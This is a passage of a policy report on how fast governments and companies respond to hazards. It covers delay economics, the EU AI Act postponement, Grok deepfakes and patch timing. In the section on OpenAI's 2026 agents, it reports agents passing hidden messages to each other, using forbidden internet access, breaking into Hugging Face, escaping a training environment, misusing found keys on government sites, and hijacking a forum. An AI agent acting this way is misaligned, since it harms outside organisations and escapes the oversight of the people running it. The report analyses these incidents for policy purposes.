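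harm = h × (T / ln 2) × (2^(L/T) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. If exposure to the product doubles every six months, it doubles three times during a lag of a year and a half. The last bracket is then 7, and the harm is 20 × 0.72 × 7, or about 101 injuries.

| Exposure | Injuries with a lag of 1.5 years | Injuries with a lag of 1 year | Injuries prevented by responding six months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
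| Stays constant | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Doubles every two years | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Doubles every year | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| Doubles every six months | 101 | 43 | 58 |

Shortening the lag by six months prevents nearly six times as many injuries in the last row as in the first. In the last row, the first month of delay adds fewer than two injuries, while one more month at the end would add about 14. People tend to underestimate such differences, so calculating them is useful.

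If the fastest feasible response would have taken six months, about 14 of the 101 injuries would have happened anyway, and the delay caused the other 87.

The formula also assumes that growth continues, that each exposed person faces the same risk throughout, and that the response ends the harm at once. If exposure stopped growing after the first year, the total would be about 83. If old products stayed in use after the response, as the early Chevrolet Cobalts did, the total would be higher.

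Uncertainty about the hazard lowers the expected benefit of speed. If the warning has a one-in-four chance of being right, responding six months sooner prevents about 14 injuries on average in the fastest-growing case, and two or three if exposure is constant. A government might reasonably pay for the faster response in the first case but not in the second. The formula leaves out the possibility that the government will learn during those six months whether the warning is right.

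### The value of waiting

A mining company that isn't sure a new mine will be profitable can do better by waiting to see where the price of copper goes. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value". *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) applies the idea to pollution rules, which, like a mine, tend to require spending that can't be recovered.

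In Pindyck's example, factories emit 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that breaks down at 2% a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. A policy costing $2 billion would end the emissions permanently. In ten years, the yearly damage per ton will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay there.

Ending the emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion in today's money, at a discount rate of 4%. The policy's net gain is $500 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adopting it. But the government could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30, in which case the gain is $1.75 billion. The chance of that is one half, and a dollar in ten years is worth 67 cents today, so waiting is worth $587 million, or $87 million more than acting now, even after allowing for ten more years of pollution.

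The result is easy to reverse. The first four rows below restate Pindyck's figures as gains over never acting, and the last two extend the example.

| Version of the example | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $500 million | $587 million |
| Pollutant breaks down by 1% a year, not 2% | $1,000 million | $838 million |
| Repeal after ten years recovers 90% of the policy's cost | $684 million | $587 million |
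| Damage per ton will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | $500 million | $1,005 million |
| Emissions grow by 1% a year and the policy costs the same | $1,333 million | $1,182 million |
| Ten years bring no new information | $500 million | $335 million |

Acting now is better when the damage lasts longer, when the government can recover about three-quarters or more of the policy's cost by repealing it, or when the hazard is growing, even by only 1% a year. In practice, though, a policy that has to stop more emissions might also cost more. In the last row, the government adopts the same policy ten years later without having learned anything, so it loses money by waiting.

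Waiting becomes more attractive in the fourth row, even though the worst case is worse. The average damage is still $20, so acting now is worth the same as before. But a government that acts now may spend $2 billion on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless, and waiting avoids that. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle".

The ten-year wait is artificial, since governments can usually act at any time. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) allows for this by letting the damage per ton drift at random, typically by about 20% a year, without ever settling. In this model, the government should wait to act until the damage reaches $32 a ton, compared with $16 if there were no uncertainty. Pindyck assumed that none of the policy's cost can be recovered, which he conceded may be extreme.

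These examples are hard to apply to serious hazards because the damage in them never becomes catastrophic. Pindyck's *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) reviewed models of climate policy and found that those without catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly. Models with catastrophes could justify earlier and deeper cuts if the chance of catastrophe rose steeply with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. But economists had largely assumed the catastrophes in those models and had little evidence of how likely they were. Saphores and Carr also found, in a different model of a lasting pollutant, that large enough uncertainty about the environment calls for cutting emissions immediately, so uncertainty alone does not justify delay.

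### Waiting before using a technology

A government can also act early against a technology's risks by delaying its use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied this choice with AI in mind in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and they will suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become.

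Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it, and suffer damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and by their formula 20 such years would lower the chance from 20% to about 8%.

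They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, adoption should be complete after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for more caution here because it raises the damage from a disaster. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little.

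These timetables depend heavily on the numbers chosen. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from using it early. In the slower case, the equations imply that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years. In the faster case, growth of 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, so waiting sacrifices very little. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster progress justifies faster adoption rather than more caution, though still not all at once.

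Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that a company will adopt a technology too early if it bears only part of the damage depends less on the exact figures. A social media company, for instance, may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology at a different rate in each sector, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date.

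Acemoglu and Lensman can recommend so much caution partly because, in their model, the government lifts its restrictions as soon as the risk has fallen far enough. Pindyck assumed nearly the opposite, that society is stuck with the policy. Real rules fall somewhere in between. The American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals was close to Pindyck's assumption, since Congress took 38 years to relax it for pesticide residues.

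### Learning by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when the technology is used. A government that keeps AI out of schools, for example, may never find out how it affects pupils.

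Whether a government can withdraw a technology can determine whether a trial is worthwhile, as an invented example shows. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each. Using it in the first period as a trial loses 0.2 on average (1 minus 30% of 4), but shows the government whether it is harmful. If the government can then withdraw a harmful technology and keep a harmless one, the second period adds 0.7 on average (70% of 1). The trial therefore gains 0.5 overall, which is better than never using the technology. If the government cannot withdraw it, use over both periods loses 0.4 on average, which is worse than never using it.

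Gans therefore favours faster adoption when a society can reverse it. When it can't, the best policy depends on how worried the government was at the start. An optimistic government should restrict use somewhat at first, while a pessimistic one may still gain from allowing a little use to learn from it.

Gans thinks laboratory testing suits products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, such as medicines. But even with medicines, testing misses side effects, and Onakpoya and colleagues found that these were often discovered years after launch.

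To be worthwhile, a trial in use must also reveal the harm while the government can still withdraw the technology. Asbestos fails this test because its cancers appeared only after the material was in buildings all over the world. Anyone who wants to learn about AI by releasing it should first make sure that someone is looking for harm and has the power to stop its use.

### The legal case for restraint

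Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, worries more about how long a hasty law will last than about the cost of complying with it. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" before turning against it. Novels, comic books, radio and video games caused similar alarm.

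Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology soon stop fitting it and tend to favour large companies, which can influence the rules and afford to comply. In 2024, for example, Mississippi passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Among the main platforms' small competitors, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

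Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts, crime and compensation for injury, and let judges apply it to new cases. This helps reduce response lag because a law against fraud covers the first AI-assisted fraud on the day it happens, without new legislation. Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants those changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

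Marchant and Dickinson both observe that agencies revise their rules slowly. Marchant worries about the hazards that remain under obsolete rules, whereas Dickinson sees slow revision as a reason to write fewer specific rules. Applied to Pindyck's example, Dickinson's point means that repeal will recover very little, which favours waiting.

Courts generally award compensation only after someone has been hurt, has worked out the cause and has sued. A lawsuit exposed GM's unrecorded change to its ignition switch, but only after people had died. The prospect of being sued can make a company more careful in advance, if it expects victims to trace the harm back to it and has enough money to be worth suing. Liability law is therefore less effective against diseases that take decades to appear, harms with many small contributors, and disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them.

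Dickinson's cases are also as selective as the European Environment Agency's, but in the opposite direction. The alarms over comic books and radio now look foolish, and they are weak evidence of how often early laws were mistaken.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against hurrying for a different reason. They think there is more time than people assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and say that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the steps they describe. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations slowly change their procedures, structures and rules to make good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to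 take decades.

If they are right, exposure grows slowly and the harm from delay falls nearer the top of the table of injuries than the bottom. Their main evidence is the gap between using AI and relying on it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Those figures come from 2024, and low use does not mean slow growth. If AI took up 2% of working hours and the share doubled every year, it would reach 32% in four years. The evidence from 2026 is only indirect. The United Nations panel noted that the software tasks leading systems can complete are getting longer rapidly. This is progress in invention, the first of the steps, and it could continue for some time while hospitals and offices changed little. It does make AI useful for many more jobs than in 2024, so the old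 figures are a poor guide to present use. Measuring AI's share of working hours every year would better show how fast use is growing.

Some harms also do not depend on organisations changing how they work. A swindler can use a chatbot to write convincing messages from the day it is released. For such harms, the number of people within reach matters more than the hours that offices spend on AI, and that number has grown very fast, as ChatGPT's first two months showed. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, praises the essay's label for AI but says its argument does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

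Other critics accept that change may be gradual at first but deny that this makes AI normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with AI 2027, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. If that is possible, the most serious danger could arise before the wider economy has adopted much AI, and counting users would give no warning of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on what developers learn from real use, which would make such a leap unlikely.

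Slow diffusion would not justify doing nothing. Narayanan himself advises policymakers to "improve resilience" and encourage wider use, and he writes in his slides that there is still work to do on catastrophic risks.

### Dividing up the decision

Whether to act early or wait depends largely on how fast exposure is growing, whether the harm is reversible, whether the government can repeal a mistaken rule, and whether waiting will bring better evidence. When British officials read Merewether and Price's asbestos survey in 1930, they had little to gain by waiting, because the lung scarring it described was permanent and proof of any further disease was decades away. Waiting would make more sense for a mild skin irritation from a new soap, since the skin would heal and better evidence would come soon.

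AI raises both reversible and irreversible problems. An agency can correct a wrong decision about someone's benefits, but once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot get every copy back. It therefore makes little sense for governments to look for one right time to regulate both.

A government can also take some measures now and decide on the rest later. Pindyck tried a version of the pollution example in which it could cut emissions partway, with each further ton costing more to prevent. When the first ton cost $4,000 to prevent, waiting was better by $68 million. An immediate cut of about 60% became better than waiting, by $76 million, when every ton was $3,000 cheaper to prevent. Pindyck's figures suggest that cheap measures are worth taking early, even while it is unclear whether expensive ones are.

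Preparation is often one of the cheap measures. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976, as one adviser proposed, would have delayed vaccination somewhat while better evidence came in, but it would have avoided a wait of months for the vaccine to be made. For the invented product at the start of this section, suppose six months of the year-and-a-half lag went on hiring inspectors and designing a test. A government that did this work before it was sure of the hazard would cut the injuries from 101 to 43. If the warning proved false, the preparation would be wasted, but the government would have no unnecessary ban to repeal.

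## How long governments and companies have taken to respond to AI harms

In April 2025, OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update. The European Union proposed its main law on AI in April 2021, and the law's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Much of the difference arises because a company can restore an earlier version of its software, while a legislature has to agree on a text and then set up the offices that enforce it.

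### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. Negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill designed mainly for software with a defined purpose. The Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | |
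| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| New date for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

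Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Built-in systems are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The postponement gave developers of stand-alone systems sixteen more months and developers of built-in systems twelve.

Lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that introduced it. The technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. They believed that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much and put the effective start of the duties at risk.

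These reasons are fair from a company's point of view, since it is hard to comply with an unfinished standard, but they concern the EU's own preparations. Pindyck's case for waiting depends on a government learning something about the damage in the meantime. The EU did not postpone the duties to find out whether hiring software treats people unfairly, a question it had already decided in 2024. The extra sixteen months are implementation lag, and an earlier start on the standards might have avoided some of it.

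The postponement took about eight months from proposal to taking effect, compared with more than three years for the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It took effect on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), six days before the duties were originally due to start.

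An amendment is simpler than a new law, but the deadline must have helped speed this one up too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Council said lawmakers had treated the new dates with "utmost priority" because the old one was so close. American workplace safety rules also moved faster when Congress or a court had set a timetable.

Many systems will remain exempt when the duties take effect in December 2027. A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Similarly, older Chevrolet Cobalts stayed on the road after GM improved the ignition switch. The exemption should matter less for software that developers update every few weeks, though much depends on which updates regulators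 consider significant.

### What 664 days measures

Figures for the speed of American AI legislation are harder to interpret. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents on AI in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, covering those whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. They report that several measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days.

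That measure is part of an act on flood forecasting. It sets up research fellowships in hydrology at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible research topic. Hung and colleagues also cite a law on AI training for government purchasing staff, which took 445 days, and part of a law against human trafficking, which took 435. None of the three restricts an AI system, so they are better evidence of how long Congress spends on minor bills than of how long it takes to respond to a hazard.

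The three are also selected examples, and Hung and colleagues give no average. An average of enacted bills, like GAO's figures for workplace standards, would leave out bills that never passed and any years when people knew of the hazard before anyone proposed a bill.

Hung and colleagues illustrate how far law lags behind the technology by noting that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. The comparison is somewhat loose, since a new version of a model does not always bring a new danger. Their counts of what the 684 documents cover are more informative. Only nine mention multi-agent risks, which arise when autonomous AI systems interact with one another, and only one of those covers them in detail. Hung and colleagues used a language model to classify the documents, so the exact numbers may be off, but federal policymakers had clearly written very little about this hazard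 by January 2026. Agents at OpenAI began causing problems of this kind in May.

### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornography with celebrities' faces added to it. A US senator introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes a year later, but it did not become law. President Donald Trump signed the first US federal law making it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, on 19 May 2025. The act gave social media platforms another year to set up a way for victims to have images removed.

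The lag from the first images to the signature was about seven and a half years. Measuring from 2017 is harsh on Congress, though, because making a convincing deepfake took skill then and most of the victims were celebrities. By 2023 a schoolboy could make one with an app. That October, a student at a Texas high school made nude images of his classmates, and the case led Senator Ted Cruz to introduce the bill the following June. The signature came nineteen months after the Texas case and eleven months after the bill's introduction.

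Regulators moved much faster when the chatbot Grok caused a similar problem. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted many of the resulting images publicly. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

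Ofcom could act within two weeks because the Online Safety Act of 2023 had already given it the powers it needed. Britain had taken four and a half years to get from a first government paper to that Act. Opening a formal investigation counts as a substantive response by Liu's test, but it does not remove any images, and the changes X made probably did more for the people in the photographs.

Within the year, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. The ban takes effect in December 2026. It covers tools built for this purpose, and also general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Lawmakers wrote that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for the ban, and did not mention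 Grok. They added it to the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, which was already under way and had to pass by August. A separate bill would almost certainly have taken longer.

### A flattering chatbot and a banned account

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI wrote the following week that it had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

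Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The lag is longer than three days if it is measured from the testers' remark, but vague unease is weak evidence, and testers must often feel it about models that turn out fine.

The update was also unusually easy to undo because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls and the company still had the old version. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer this kind of correctable technology.

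In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over content about violence. Staff considered alerting the Canadian police, but the company decided it had not seen a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

OpenAI banned the account about eight months before the shooting. Calling this a slow response would be misleading, because OpenAI noticed the account, considered whether to report it to the police and decided not to. Critics can fault the standard it used, but a lower one would send the police many more reports about people who never harm anyone. The right standard depends on how many such accounts OpenAI bans and how many of their owners turn violent. It is also uncertain whether the police could have prevented the shooting.

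### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed chronology, so the lag is easier to divide into stages than in most cases.

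| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage |
| 8 July | Staff finish rebuilding the system; agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
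| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the team's observation and the alert. The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, or at least not what it meant. They fixed the outage, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. GM had the same problem when its engineers knew about the new ignition switch and its crash investigators did not. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up the hazard, so a rule about who had to be told might have helped more than a better alarm.

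OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of the alert and said so publicly a day later. By then the intrusion was ten days old, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

OpenAI also paused some of its training, though accounts of the timing differ. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) appeared on 18 August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards). The pause therefore came between a few days and a month after the alert.

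In its August report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter isolation, less internet access for agents and more monitoring. On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

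Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked. If so, a simple remedy is to require the person who acknowledges an alert to confirm that the run has stopped. Two and a half hours is very short for a response lag, but agents can do a lot in that time. In July they had gone from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of its servers in about a day.

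On 25 September, OpenAI announced a second pause, covering the training and testing of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, which would mean the pause began on the day of the escape. That report and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the restart.

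The September escape showed that OpenAI had not fully dealt with the problem when its first pause ended. But it did far less damage than the July escape, and OpenAI caught it in minutes instead of weeks, so the August measures probably helped. What happens with the next models will show whether the September measures were enough.

OpenAI took much longer to tell some of the outsiders affected. In June, one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The company also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki forum to exchange messages, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. On 25 September, it disclosed that its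 agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. They had used access keys they found online to collect Census Bureau data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere.

These disclosures make OpenAI look worse than its competitors, which may be unfair. Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. OpenAI's lags can be measured in days because it published the dates, but outsiders could not measure the lag of a company that disclosed nothing.

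### Washington's response

The US government responded to the events of the summer with a voluntary framework for the most advanced AI models. Officials agreed on it with the leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the text. The meeting was meant to clear up confusion about how the government would treat such models, so it might have taken place even if the Hugging Face incident had not happened.

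In late September Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

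The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. By Liu's test, neither it nor the August framework is a substantive response, because neither changes an enforceable duty. The test may be a little strict here, since an auditor who finds that an automatic shutdown does not work could prevent harm even if no law required the audit. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave when complying becomes inconvenient. The Senate also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The investigation can uncover facts, but it cannot require a company to change anything unless Congress passes a law.

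### Days, months and years

The cases roughly fit a common impression that companies react in days, regulators in weeks or months, and legislatures in years.

| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a training run | Alert, 20 September 2026 | Someone stops the run by hand | About 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | End of release, 25 April 2025 | Start of withdrawal, 28 April 2025 | 3 days |
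| Ofcom investigates Grok | Images spread, around New Year 2026 | Formal investigation, 12 January 2026 | Under 2 weeks |
| X restricts Grok's editing of real people | Images spread, around New Year 2026 | Announcement, 14 January 2026 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI acts on its agents' behaviour | A team notices it, late May 2026 | Tests start to stop, 19 July 2026 | Nearly 8 weeks |
| OpenAI informs Australia | Breach, June 2026 | Authorities hear of it, September 2026 | About 3 months |
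| EU bans AI tools for sexual deepfakes | Grok images spread, around New Year 2026 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months |
| US outlaws publishing sexual deepfakes | First images, late 2017 | President signs, May 2025 | 7.5 years |
| EU regulates stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

Some responses were faster than usual. OpenAI responded quickly when it could see a problem and fix it alone. It took weeks when its teams had to share information with each other, and months when it had to tell a foreign government something embarrassing. The EU took under a year to ban a kind of AI system when it had a bill in progress and a deadline it could not miss.

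The lags are also measured from different starting points. The lag for the GPT-4o update starts at its release, while the lag for American law on deepfakes starts when the first images appeared, long before most people had heard of them. Measured from the Texas case, the American lag would be nineteen months instead of 7.5 years and would look much closer to the EU's.

A company's fast response also applies to fewer products than a statute does. When OpenAI withdrew its update, other companies' chatbots continued to flatter people, and the restrictions on Grok had no effect on the many apps made specifically to undress people in photographs. A statute applies to all of these products, including those from companies that would never act voluntarily.

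The table includes only cases that made the news, so it leaves out faults that companies fixed before users noticed and incidents that they never disclosed. Leaving out the first group makes companies look slower than they are, and leaving out the second makes them look faster.

### How much existing law already covers

A delay in passing an AI law does little harm if other laws already deal with the problem. Hung and colleagues, who looked only at documents specifically about AI, found that finance was the sector worst covered relative to its risks. A panel of experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention it. Yet finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the United States, and a bank that cheats its customers breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Hung and colleagues accept this and say their counts cannot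 show that the sector lacks protection, but they suspect that general rules miss some problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

People in the EU also keep some protection during the postponement, which lasts until December 2027. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices must still meet the EU's product safety laws, and data protection law covers personal information in AI systems. The amendment allows the Commission to waive some of the AI Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection.

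People who deal with stand-alone systems lose more from the delay. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program can complain under existing discrimination and data protection laws, but first has to find out that a program made the decision and that it treats some groups worse. The AI Act would require the developer to look for such problems before selling the program. The general law that Dickinson favours works best for harms that victims can see and trace, and they often can't see or trace bias in hiring software.

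The main gap in European law on sexual deepfakes was the lack of a duty on companies that supply the tools. In many countries, people who made or shared these images could already be prosecuted, and EU lawmakers noted in the preamble to the amendment that the conduct they were banning might also break criminal law. The ban adds a duty on suppliers, which could prevent far more harm than prosecuting users one at a time, because one change to an image generator affects every user.

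Existing law fits AI agents least well. Hacking laws usually apply to a person who meant to break into a computer, and OpenAI described its agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". A victim could still sue the company for negligence, but would have to show what a careful company would have done, and courts have little experience with that question. Data breach laws generally require a company to tell people when their personal information leaks, so they may not apply when an agent gets past a website's restrictions without reaching any private records. A law that set a deadline for reporting AI incidents would cover that case.

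Laws that aren't specific to AI can also delay a response. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for AI development to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. According to TechSpot, this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint pause in training can look much like such an agreement. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem but gives its competitors time to catch up. Governments that want to allow joint safety pauses could write a narrow exemption for them, supervised by a regulator, before the next incident requires one.

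## Software flaws: time to attack and time to repair

Every year, cybersecurity researchers measure how quickly attackers and defenders act across thousands of organisations. A software flaw usually gets a dated public entry, the software's maker issues a fix (a patch), and scanning software records when each machine receives the patch. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used.

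Time to attack runs from when a flaw becomes public until someone first uses it in an attack, and time to repair runs from the same point until most affected systems have the fix. If the attack comes first, attackers can reach every unrepaired system in the meantime. Time to repair mostly measures implementation lag, because by the time a flaw is public, it has been verified and a remedy usually exists.

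### The two clocks in 2025

Google's researchers found that in 2018 attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after a fix came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025, attacks began an average of about seven days before the fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) bases the 2025 figure on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

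The negative average is a poor measure of how fast attackers move once a flaw is public. If they use one flaw 60 days before its fix and another 46 days after, the average is also minus seven days. The average has fallen partly because attackers use more flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so organisations have no fix to install.

The security company Rapid7 instead measures the time until CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median falling from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only after learning of an attack, so the first attacks came earlier. Both companies count only flaws that someone attacked, which by Rapid7's figures were 0.8% of those disclosed in 2025. Defenders therefore do most of their urgent repairs on flaws that nobody ever attacks, but they cannot know in advance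 which ones those are.

Repair takes much longer. Verizon, the American telecoms company, studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue. The median time to fix a flaw fully was 43 days in its 2026 report, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reported. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably covers only these completed repairs.

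Verizon drew partly on more than a billion repair records from Qualys, a company that sells scanning software. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), Qualys's own account of the data, gives a median of only nine days from detection to closure. This figure seems to count each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has fixed it on every machine. Verizon's measure reflects the danger better, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired machine.

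| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant | Release of the fix | First attack | Mean of 63 days (2018) | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Median of 8.5 days | Median of 5 days |
| Verizon | Detection of the flaw | Full repair in an organisation | Median of 32 days | Median of 43 days |
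| Qualys | Listing by CISA | 28 days later | 27% still open (2024) | 35% still open (2025) |

Qualys recorded 527 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine in 2025, compared with 296 million in 2024. Its percentages imply that organisations closed about 343 million of the 2025 cases within 28 days, nearly 60% more than the year before, but the number still open after 28 days also grew. Some of the growth in recorded cases may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

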